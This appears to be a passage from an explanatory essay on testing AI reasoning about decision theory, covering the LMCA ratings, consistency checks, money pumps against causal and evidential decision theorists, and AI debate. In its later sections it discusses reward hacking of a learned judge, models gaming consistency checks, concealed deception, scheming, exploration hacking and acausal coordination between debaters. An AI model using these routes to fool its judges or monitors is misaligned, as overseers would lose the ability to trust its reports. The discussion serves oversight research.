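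The other raters offer only limited protection. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner built the dataset together, and all four are now listed under Redwood Research in the Index's announcement. One of the position texts is a blog post by Oesterheld, who also wrote the main case for cooperating with distant agents. This doesn't show that the ratings are slanted, but people who work together and take the same literature seriously are likely to find similar considerations obvious and similar examples persuasive, so we can't detect their shared assumptions by checking whether they agree.

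A harder test for decision theory would recruit committed two-boxers and one-boxers from outside the group and have them rate the same critiques of both views. If they agreed about as well as Cooper and Oesterheld do, a developer would have good reason to trust the ratings on this subject. If each camp gave lower ratings to objections to its own view, the LMCA ratings would reproduce the split found in the survey.

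### How well do models match the ratings?

If a model were scored by the average squared difference between its overall ratings and the human's, it could do well by ignoring the arguments and giving everything the average rating, a bit over 0.3. Only a few frontier models in the 2025 tests did better than this strategy would.

Cooper and colleagues therefore score how a model *ranks* critiques of the same position. For each pair, the loss is zero if the model puts them in the same order as the human rater, the difference between the human's two ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. Cooper rated the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 and 1, so reversing them would give a loss of 1. Reversing two critiques that she rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give a loss of only 0.02. The *ranking error* averages this loss over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

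These are some of the results from September 2025, with 95% margins of around 0.02:

| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

GPT-5 had less than half the error of random ratings, while two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than random. Newer and larger models generally did better, even though Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users or avoid controversy might make them worse critics.

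Researchers now report LMCA results on a different scale, which Epoch AI describes as 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. A model that reproduced the human ratings exactly would get 100. But human ratings contain unpredictable noise, and Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the best possible ratings would score about 85. This is a ceiling on agreement with these experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong, and its score would look like that of a slightly worse model.

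LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The decision-theory test DTBench and the consistency test ACCoRD contribute 20% each. With a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the ceiling for the whole index is about 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. Perfect scores on the two smaller tests would add 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 or so on LMCA. Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027, after which it would no longer help much in telling the best models apart.

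An index score is a poor guide to the quality of a model's advice about decision theory. A model could improve its score by getting better at judging arguments about politics or the philosophy of mind, or by learning DTBench's agreed answers without judging any argument better.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, too. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), researchers used up to 747 human-written critiques from LMCA to check whether their training had changed how well models judge arguments. The original prompt for all seven scores isn't public, so they wrote their own. They treat only the difference between a model's scores before and after training as meaningful.

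### Does more thinking help?

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that extended "thinking", the long private reasoning that developers train mainly on mathematics and programming, made little difference to how well models judged arguments. With it, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to conceptual ones.

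A later study, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, did find a benefit from having a model write out its reasoning before giving a rating, compared with rating immediately. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the ranking error from 0.0651 to 0.0501. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model, the error fell only from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

The two findings are compatible. The prompt in the 2025 tests asked every model to think step by step, so those tests measured what extended thinking adds to ordinary written reasoning. The later study measured what written reasoning adds to an immediate answer. That study was also small, tested a newer model, and gave no margins of error. A user can reasonably ask an AI to write out its assessment of an argument before scoring it, but there is less evidence that a very long assessment is better than a short one.

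### Training a judge on the ratings

The same researchers then tried to train the smaller model, Qwen, to judge better. They gave it a position and a critique, asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Training moved those probabilities towards the human rating, with a smaller penalty for digits close to that rating than for digits far from it. Because the model gave its rating without reasoning first, the researchers needed only ratings from experts, which are much easier to get than example explanations.

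They repeated the training on five different splits of the data and tested each time on critiques the model hadn't seen. The error fell in all five, closing about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8. On one split, it fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758. Training four times as long on that split, although with fewer critiques, reduced it to 0.0532.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one split of the data, the test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, while the trained version scored none that high. For 42 equally weak critiques written by humans, the share scored that high fell from 10% to zero.

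This could mean that the original model was mistaking fluent, confident prose for good argument. It could also be a result of how Cooper and colleagues built the dataset. They used AI judges to select model-written critiques for LMCA and deliberately kept some that the judges overrated, so the dataset has disproportionately many poor critiques that models overrate. Style could mislead the trained judge too, because the long critiques that the LMCA team wrote are nearly always strong, and a model could learn to recognise the team's writing.

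To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained judge kept its advantage. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original judge in two of the five divisions. The researchers suspect that they had stopped training too early, because in another division, where the trained judge already beat the original in Mandarin, longer training cut its error further, from 0.0835 to 0.0547. The results on reworded critiques make it unlikely that the judge had simply memorised phrases. They don't rule out cues that survive rewording, as the researchers point out, and length might be one such cue.

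The next step for a developer would be to reward a model for writing arguments that the judge rates highly. The researchers propose this and expect *reward hacking* to be a major challenge, meaning that the model would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. If the original Qwen were the judge, for example, the model could earn high ratings for well-written junk. The trained judge would be harder to fool, but its perfect record on 58 critiques is still compatible with a failure rate of about 5%, and nobody wrote those critiques to fool it. A model under training might produce millions of arguments, and the training would reinforce any bad ones that the judge rated highly.

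### From good grading to good conclusions

A developer who solved all of this and had a judge that rated every critique perfectly would still need a way to get from ratings to an answer. Cooper and colleagues assume that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on conclusions. In support, they correctly observe that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments, but people also reach mistaken conclusions that way.

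Ratings of individual critiques can't simply be combined into a verdict on a theory. Suppose two critiques of EDT each deserve strength and centrality ratings whose product is 0.5. Someone convinced of EDT should keep a quarter of her confidence if the critiques make separate points, but half if they make the same point in different words. The judge would also have to rate critiques of CDT, and might find two that are just as good. LMCA compares the quality of objections to a view, and a model could get every comparison right while being wrong about which view to hold.

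The judge also rates only critiques that somebody has written. The charitable foundation in the earlier example could collect ten critiques of the recommendation to cooperate with distant agents, and the judge could rate them all correctly. But if none mentioned the sacrifices of other agents who share the foundation's values, the foundation would still expect to gain from cooperating. An AI that both recommends a policy and supplies the critiques of it has a lot of control over what the judge sees.

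Decision theorists are some evidence against expecting too much from human experts. They know the arguments about Newcomb's problem better than anybody, and some of them rate the other side's arguments quite fairly. Lewis called the dispute over one-boxers ending up richer a standoff, and Schwarz admits that he can't give one-boxers an argument they would have to accept, yet both remained two-boxers. By grading the arguments fairly, they could identify which ones failed to settle the matter, but people who agreed with them about that could still one-box.

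In the survey, 73% of decision theorists take both boxes, compared with 39% of all philosophers. Studying the arguments may lead people to two-box, but people who already find two-boxing natural may also be more likely to become decision theorists, or students may adopt their teachers' view along with the arguments. The first explanation would be encouraging, but a survey that records each person's opinion once can't distinguish it from the others. Researchers could follow students through a course that gives the best arguments on both sides, in varying order, and record how their answers change. They would learn whether the arguments move people towards one answer, but would still have to argue about whether it was right.

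## What do consistency checks catch and miss?

We can sometimes prove that an AI has made a mistake by asking it several related questions and showing that its answers can't all be right. This doesn't require knowing the right answer or finding an expert who does.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to "one-boxing is rational". In a separate conversation, it gives 0.75 to "EDT is correct and one-boxing is rational". The longer statement can only be true if the shorter one is, so it can't be more probable. At least one of the two numbers is wrong, whatever the truth about Newcomb's problem.

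The check doesn't show which number is wrong. The model could pass it by raising the first to 0.75, lowering the second to 0.70, or cutting both to nearly zero, as a two-boxer would recommend.

A pair of bets illustrates the same point. If the model treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if EDT is correct and one-boxing is rational. It will also sell, for 70 cents, a ticket worth $1 if one-boxing is rational. It is then down 5 cents and can't win them back, because whenever the ticket it bought pays out, the ticket it sold does too. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Nobody could settle these bets, since there is no agreed way to find out who won, but the model loses at least 5 cents whichever answer is correct.

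### From chess to forecasting

Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs in a similar way. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed it for models whose individual decisions people can't grade because the models are better than any human at the task. Their checks use rules about how the true answers to related questions must be related. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. People must be able to verify the rule, but they don't need to know the true answers.

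Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet rotating or mirroring a position sometimes changed Leela's estimate of a player's chances by as much as 69%. Even one such failure proves that a model is inconsistent, but errors this large were rare, and a model can pass a random sample of checks and still be inconsistent. When the researchers searched for positions likely to cause trouble instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many failures.

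Chess games and forecasting questions eventually have outcomes, so researchers can test whether consistent models are also more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to a range of language models and compared the violations with the models' Brier scores, which measure the squared error of their forecasts. One check was whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that part of the overall correlation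 comes from better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

Nobody can calculate these correlations for decision theory, because there are no outcomes to compare the answers with. The forecasting results are at best indirect evidence that a model with consistent answers about Newcomb's problem is more likely to be right, though it is plausible that such a model has reasoned about the problem more carefully.

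Researchers also have to separate inconsistency from noise, since a model may answer the same question slightly differently each time. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts, and ignore anything below 0.01. The gap between 0.70 and 0.75 in the opening example comes to about 0.003, so they would ignore it. A user who got those two numbers would need to ask both questions several more times before concluding that the model is inconsistent.

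The result of a consistency check can also depend on how the researcher gets probabilities from the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they took the probabilities from the model's first word, the sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to state a probability, the average difference was 0.122. With the first method, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

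The best models now pass many simple checks. Li and colleagues cite research in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1, and *LogiConBench*, a newer test of logical consistency, reports that leading models score above 95% on older tests. These models still have much more trouble with conceptual questions.

### Checking conceptual views with ACCoRD

ACCoRD, the consistency test in Cooper and colleagues' index, collects probabilities or preference orderings on conceptual issues from separate instances of a model and checks whether they are consistent with each other. One rule, from the opening example, is that A must be at least as probable as A and B together. The full dataset has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types. Models wrote the constraints and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 (about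 4%) by hand, and only these count towards the index.

The manual check matters because a faulty constraint would penalise a consistent model. Suppose a constraint required the probability that one-boxing is rational to be at least as high as the probability that EDT is correct. This constraint is easy to mistake for a logical truth, but it assumes that EDT recommends one-boxing, and some refinements of EDT recommend two-boxing. Someone who thinks one of those refinements is correct could violate the constraint without contradicting herself. The opening example avoids the problem because its longer statement includes the claim that one-boxing is rational.

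Cooper and colleagues report that in August 2026 even the best model's ACCoRD score was still well below the maximum of 100, and they are very uncertain about when models will reach it. They treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as good evidence that people shouldn't, by default, trust its reasoning about them.

This kind of check could help the charitable foundation whose AI recommended cooperating with a million distant agents. The AI calculated a gain of 9 units by assuming that the foundation's cooperation makes each agent 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. The foundation could ask the AI in one new conversation how likely a distant agent is to cooperate if the foundation does, and in another how likely it is if the foundation doesn't. If the answers were 51% and 50.8%, the difference would be 0.2 points, and the expected gain would fall from 9 units to 1. The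 foundation would then know that the figure of 9 was unstable, though not which estimate to believe.

### Two consistent reasoners

Now suppose the foundation consults two AIs, one that follows causal decision theory and one that follows evidential decision theory. Each is certain of its theory and always applies it correctly.

| Statement | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing is rational | 0 | 1 |
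| Two-boxing is rational | 1 | 0 |
| EDT is correct and one-boxing is rational | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperating with an exact twin is rational | 0 | 1 |

Both columns satisfy every rule of probability. The AIs could answer thousands more questions with coherently ordered preferences and pass every check. Yet they disagree about Newcomb's problem and would give the foundation opposite advice. If there is a right answer, at least one of them is badly wrong, but consistency checks can't detect the error because they compare a system's answers only with one another.

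An undecided model might do worse on ACCoRD than either of these dogmatic ones. If it gives some credence to each theory, it has to keep many intermediate probabilities consistent with one another, while a model that is certain of everything can mostly apply its theory. A developer who chose between models by consistency could therefore favour the more dogmatic one.

Fluri and colleagues also assume that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it. Some people doubt that the dispute between CDT and EDT has one. If they are right, a failed check does not prove that an answer is false, although the user still has no reason to act on one conflicting answer over the other.

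### The same problem in disguise

Another way to test a model is to change a decision problem's story but not its structure, and see whether the model's answer changes. The *Smoking Lesion* problem is an old example. A lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and the agent would enjoy it. Under CDT, she should smoke, since smoking can't give her the lesion. Under the simplest form of EDT, she shouldn't, since smokers are more likely to have the lesion. The problem has the same structure as the kitten and the parasite.

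The *tickle defence* is an argument that EDT recommends smoking after all. If the lesion works by making people crave cigarettes, the agent can notice her own craving before she decides. Once she knows about the craving, smoking may give her no further evidence about the lesion.

Suppose, for example, that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of people with the lesion crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of those with the craving, 80% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Of those without the craving, 10% smoke.

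| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 81% | 25% |
| People with the craving | 90% | 90% |
| People without the craving | 10% | 10% |

In the population as a whole, smoking is strong evidence of having the lesion. But an agent who already knows that she has the craving has a 90% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes, so EDT recommends smoking. The defence works only if she can notice whatever links the lesion to smoking. If the lesion made people smoke without causing any feeling they could detect, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion, and EDT would still recommend against it.

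FDT also recommends smoking, for the same reason that it recommends petting the kitten. In a forum comment, Cooper reported that Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a disguised version of the problem, one of the DTBench questions about which choices a model itself endorses. Both FDT and EDT, given the tickle defence, recommend the equivalent of smoking. Cooper lists this as a question on which the model gave the CDT answer, which is puzzling because CDT also recommends smoking in the standard problem.

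A single answer can't show whether the model failed to recognise the structure under the new story or rejects the tickle defence and follows a simpler version of EDT. A tester could find out by giving it the original problem and asking about the defence directly. If it accepted the defence and recommended smoking in the original, its answer to the disguised version would be inconsistent with its other answers.

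The tester must also check that the questions are about the same thing. Another DTBench question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training program will make an agent behave more like a causal decision theorist. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, and "No" counts as the CDT answer. But Cooper points out that the question is obviously about other things too. A committed evidentialist could also answer "No" if she thought assistants had no duty to give such warnings.

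People who disagree about decision theory also disagree about which problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an argument that one-boxing is irrational for the same reason that refusing to smoke clearly is: neither choice can affect what it is evidence of. Anyone who accepts the analogy would say that a model that smokes and one-boxes has contradicted itself. Supporters of FDT would say the model got both right, because the predictor models the agent's decision and the lesion doesn't. Chess players can settle whether two boards are equivalent by consulting the rules, but decision theorists have no such rules for comparing problems. They all accept that replacing boxes with envelopes changes nothing, but a test that relies on less superficial equivalences may assume part of what the theories dispute.

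### Taking money from a causal decision theorist

Dutch books can also test a theory. If following a theory's advice at every step guarantees the agent an avoidable loss, the theory's recommendations seem inconsistent with one another. Such arguments are often called *money pumps*.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer can buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% reliable, and he can't randomise in a way that she can't predict.

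An EDT agent thinks that whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. He expects to lose 25 cents by buying, so he declines. A CDT agent reasons that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box has money in it. His probabilities for the two boxes being full must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it for $1 and then realises that it is probably empty.

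Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a sure loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to avoid the offer. He can't bind himself to refuse it, and he foresees that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. Under CDT, he should therefore pay the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

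The seller only needs to predict the buyer more accurately than a coin toss would. This answers the objection a causal decision theorist might raise, that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 51% of the time and puts in $2.02 instead of $3, the CDT agent still expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. She could predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she had its source code.

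The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. This would make him money if the seller couldn't predict the toss, but orthodox CDT never requires him to use the coin. A seller who could see him tossing it could also empty both boxes, and then the buyer would go back to choosing a box himself.

Requiring choices to be ratifiable, meaning that they still look best once the agent knows he will make them, doesn't help either. Unless he can flip a coin to decide, he has no ratifiable option. If he expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy neither, both look full.

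Other replies change the theory. The buyer could follow the plan he would have chosen on Monday if he could have bound himself to it. This saves him the 20 cents, but he would still buy a box if there were no Monday offer. The rule also makes choices depend on irrelevant details. An agent who follows it might one-box in Newcomb's problem only because she had to decide whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examined her.

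A more promising change is to let the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. For each box, there is a set under which it is probably empty, so he buys neither. He can still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a modified CDT might avoid the problem this way, but call their first case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT".

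### Blackmailing an evidential decision theorist

EDT agents are vulnerable to a different scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer list *XOR Blackmail*, which Levinstein and Soares discussed in 2020, among the cases in which EDT's advice changes over time. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly reliable predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and only sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

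Once she has the letter, paying is proof that her house is sound and refusing is proof that it has termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites and only means that she is the kind of person who gets letters when her house is sound.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. An agent who would refuse to pay loses $1,000,000 in 1% of cases, or $10,000 on average. An agent who would pay has the same average loss from termites and also pays $1,000 in the other 99% of cases, so she loses $10,990 on average. CDT and FDT agents refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a related problem, Evidential Blackmail, in which the bad news is a scandal.

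Someone could turn this into a sure loss much like the buyer's. Before any letter can arrive, a lawyer offers the EDT agent a $500 contract that will prevent her from paying the blackmailer. She expects to lose $10,990 without it and $10,500 with it, so she signs. Whether or not she has termites, she is $500 worse off than if she had turned down the contract and refused to pay the blackmailer. Conitzer also published a different Dutch book against evidential decision theorists in 2015, based on the Sleeping Beauty problem.

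A defender of EDT can answer that the agent learns something between the two choices. Before the letter arrives, signing the contract is evidence about whether she will get one. Once it has arrived, she needs to know what her payment is evidence of now. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar point about how EDT's advice changes in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They think CDT's inconsistency in their own case is worse, because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain why the buyer's view of his choice changes.

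That is a real difference between the cases, but it matters only to someone who thinks that learning something can excuse a sure loss. Supporters of updateless theories reject that idea and think both the buyer and the blackmail victim should have stuck to the plan that looked best at the start.

### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

The first version of the offer, without the choice on Monday, can't prove that CDT is irrational without relying on a disputed theory. The expected loss of 25 cents comes from treating the buyer's choice as evidence about the boxes, but by his own calculation he gains 50 cents or more. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two sides disagree partly about what "expectations" means. Recording the buyer's losses over many rounds would only restart the argument about average payoffs.

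The sure loss avoids this difficulty, because everyone agrees that the buyer ends up 20 cents poorer than if he had refused both offers. But showing that he is irrational requires a further principle, such as that a rational agent's choices, taken together, should never leave her worse off in every case than some other sequence she could have chosen. A causal decision theorist can reject this principle. On Monday, the buyer couldn't choose to refuse both offers, because he couldn't control what he would do on Tuesday. Given what he expected to do, paying 20 cents was sensible. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that even an EDT agent would pay on Monday if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday. So the buyer's mistake, if he made one, was to be willing to buy a box on Tuesday, and CDT and EDT disagree about whether that is a mistake.

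Rejecting the principle is awkward because some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it odd to accept those arguments but not apply the principle elsewhere. Yet someone who applies it without exceptions will find that it also counts against EDT, and may end up with an updateless theory that requires her to leave behind $1,000 she can see. She has to decide which of these conclusions she finds hardest to accept. An AI that presents a money pump as a *proof* that CDT is false leaves out this decision.

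Money pumps have a more direct use in engineering. Few people would pay to set up Newcomb's problem, since it gives money away, but a seller who can take money from CDT agents has a reason to look for them. If others can read an AI's code, its developer should care about such sellers even if she thinks CDT is the correct theory of rationality. She should also care about blackmailers who look for EDT agents.

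### Training a model to be consistent

If inconsistency is a warning sign, a developer may want to train it away. Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler method, using a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted the model's forecasts to fit together. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

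They also warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to satisfy them without forecasting any better. Answering 50% to everything satisfies seven of their ten rules. It also satisfies the rule in the opening example, because a model that gave 50% to both statements about one-boxing would no longer rank the longer one higher. But the model would fail the rule about conditional probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and its answers for CDT, EDT and FDT would add up to 150%.

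A more capable model might learn a subtler trick, such as slightly lowering its probability whenever a statement contains "and". Before the training, a user who saw it give 0.70 to a claim about Newcomb's problem and 0.75 to a conjunction containing that claim could tell that it had no settled view. Afterwards it might give 0.70 and 0.65 and still have no settled view. A developer could guard against this by training on some of ACCoRD's 18 types of constraint and testing on the others. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary invent new checks that it expects the model to fail. These precautions would expose narrow tricks, but not a model that had become consistent by dogmatically adopting one theory.

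Training a model to give consistent answers could also make its deception harder to detect. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might help to catch a model that lies, assuming that an honest model can stay consistent more easily. But this training would give the model practice at keeping false answers consistent. If it promoted a bargaining policy for reasons it concealed, its stated probabilities and preferences might all support the policy, and a reviewer would find no contradiction.

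williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, has a broader worry about making models better at reasoning of this kind. The post argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming against their developers. On this view, a model that worked out what its values implied might pursue bad ones more coherently. The proposal that williawa criticises acknowledges the risk, but expects better conceptual reasoning to speed up safety research more than it speeds up scheming.

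## Can debate reduce the question to one a human can judge?

A model that has dogmatically adopted one decision theory can answer thousands of related questions without contradicting itself. A second model might still expose weaknesses in its arguments if rewarded for doing so. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, often a person, picks the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that once AI systems match or exceed human abilities, people may find it hard to judge what those systems do, but they could have another superhuman system point out the flaws.

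### From a whole argument to one claim

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*. A recursive debate goes like this:

1. The judge asks a question, and the two debaters give different answers.
2. One debater supports its answer with a few simpler claims.
3. The other debater picks one of those claims and disputes it.
4. The first debater supports the disputed claim with simpler claims still, and they repeat the process until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.
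5. The debater who is right about that last claim wins.

If each claim rests on ten simpler ones and the argument is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, but the judge only has to decide one of them. The others still matter, because a debater that expects a line of argument to fail further down has a reason to avoid it, and its opponent has a reason to steer towards it. The forum version of the sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares a debate to a game of Go, which follows a single path through the possible moves but still gives evidence of who is the better player.

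Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to *polynomial-time* calculations can reach the right verdict on any question in PSPACE. Polynomial-time calculations are those whose length grows manageably with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an astronomical number of steps. A typical example is working out who would win a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. The judge couldn't examine every possible continuation, but can see who wins when the debaters play the game out. UK AISI notes that the range of questions is larger still with *cross-examination*, a variant that penalizes debaters for inconsistent claims.

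The theorem assumes that the judge decides the last claim correctly. If the judge can't, the verdict may be wrong however well the debaters argue. This isn't a concern with a board game, where the judge can easily see who has won, but it is the main difficulty with decision theory.

### A debate about Newcomb's problem

As an invented example, suppose debater A argues for one-boxing and debater B for two-boxing, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Part of their debate might look like this:

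- A: The agent should take one box.
  - One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. (The judge can do the sum.)
  - An agent should choose the act whose performers do better on average. (B disputes this.)
    - B: She should compare her options with the contents of the box held fixed, because her choice can't change them.
      - Whether the box is full or empty, taking both pays $1,000 more. (The judge can subtract.)
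      - A friend who could see into the box would therefore tell her to take both, whatever was in it. (The judge can follow the step.)
      - She should take advice that she knows a better-informed friend would give her. (A disputes this.)
        - A: People who take that advice find the opaque box empty 99% of the time. (The judge can confirm the figure, but has to decide whether it is a reason to ignore the friend.)

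The judge can check the arithmetic and would rule against a debater who disputed it, so two competent debaters will agree on it and move quickly to the friend's advice. The judge will then rule for B if they think the agent should listen to her friend, and for A if they don't. The debate has protected the judge from mistakes about the payoffs and the rules of the game, but the verdict still depends on whether the comparison should hold the box's contents fixed, which one-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about.

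More capable debaters might reach this point sooner or choose a different one. Debater A could argue from the twin prisoner's dilemma, hoping the judge finds it sensible to cooperate with an exact copy. Debater B could argue from the kitten and the parasite, where refusing to pet the kitten seems silly. If the judge sides with A about the twins and with B about the kitten, the verdict could depend on which debater gets the debate to end on its preferred example.

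Debate is more useful to the charitable foundation whose AI recommended cooperating with distant agents. An opposing AI could win by pointing out that the calculation leaves out the sacrifices of like-minded agents, and the foundation could confirm the omission itself. If the opponent is capable and is trying to win, its failure to object is better evidence for the recommendation than the first AI's own report that it found no problems.

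Other parts of the foundation's question don't get easier when the debaters divide them up. The debaters could split the AI's estimate of the correlation with distant agents into claims about evolution, culture and reasoning, but the judge would still have to decide how agents that nobody has observed would respond to a dilemma.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater could also win with an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither has enough computation to find it.

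For example, suppose a debater adds up 1,000 estimates, one for each type of civilisation, to argue that a bargain with distant civilisations has a positive expected value. One estimate is badly wrong, and checking any of them takes months. The opponent has good reason to doubt the total, perhaps because a different method gives a negative one, but can only guess which estimate to dispute. It will guess right in about one debate in 1,000 and lose the others because the estimate it disputes is sound.

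Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to deal with this. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. In the example, it could give each estimate a 99.9% chance of being sound. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are sound is only about 37%, so the estimator can consistently doubt the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is. To beat it, the prover would have to show where those probabilities are wrong, which is difficult if the prover can't find the flaw either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) summarises the result as showing that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest opponent's.

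*Stability* means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. The argument with 1,000 estimates isn't stable, because if the estimator raises each probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance that all of them are sound rises from 37% to 90%. According to UK AISI, the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, so it is safe to use on them but not useful.

The foundation's question may well be unstable too. Its expected gain of 9 units becomes a loss of 1 if its estimate of the correlation is one percentage point too high. Newcomb's problem is stable because small changes in the predictor's 99% accuracy don't affect what EDT or CDT recommends. It is hard for the judge because of the disputed comparison, which prover-estimator debate wasn't designed to settle.

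It can even make one kind of mistake harder to spot. UK AISI warns that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims, and that judges who see only the final claims might not notice. Consider this argument:

- A rational agent does what she can expect to leave her better off.
- An agent in Newcomb's problem can expect one-boxing to leave her better off.
- Therefore, one-boxing is rational.

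A two-boxer who saw only the first claim might accept it, taking "better off" to mean better off than if she had chosen differently. If she saw only the second, she might accept that too, taking it to mean that one-boxers usually end up richer. But she wouldn't accept both under any single meaning of "better off". Cross-examination can catch inconsistencies like this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. UK AISI hopes future protocols will combine the two.

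The guarantees also assume that debaters play nearly optimally, which developers would have to train models to do. A model might instead avoid certain winning moves during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, it might withhold a counterargument to keep humans from learning about it. UK AISI doesn't know how to rule this out and describes it as a major gap in the sketch.

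The debaters' own decision theory could matter. Only one debater can win, but copies that follow EDT or FDT might still both keep quiet about an objection if they cared about something besides the reward. UK AISI's list of weaknesses in its argument includes the similar possibility that separate runs of the same system could coordinate acausally. A developer who used debate to decide which decision theory to give an AI would therefore need to know something about the debaters' decision theory.

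### When the judge's answer is correct by definition

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, and UK AISI's sketch of one separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that debate gives nearly the same answers as a hypothetical process, M, that would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide the outcome of each path. Running M would take far too much computation, so debate is used as a shortcut to its answer. The second claim is that M's answers are mostly true.

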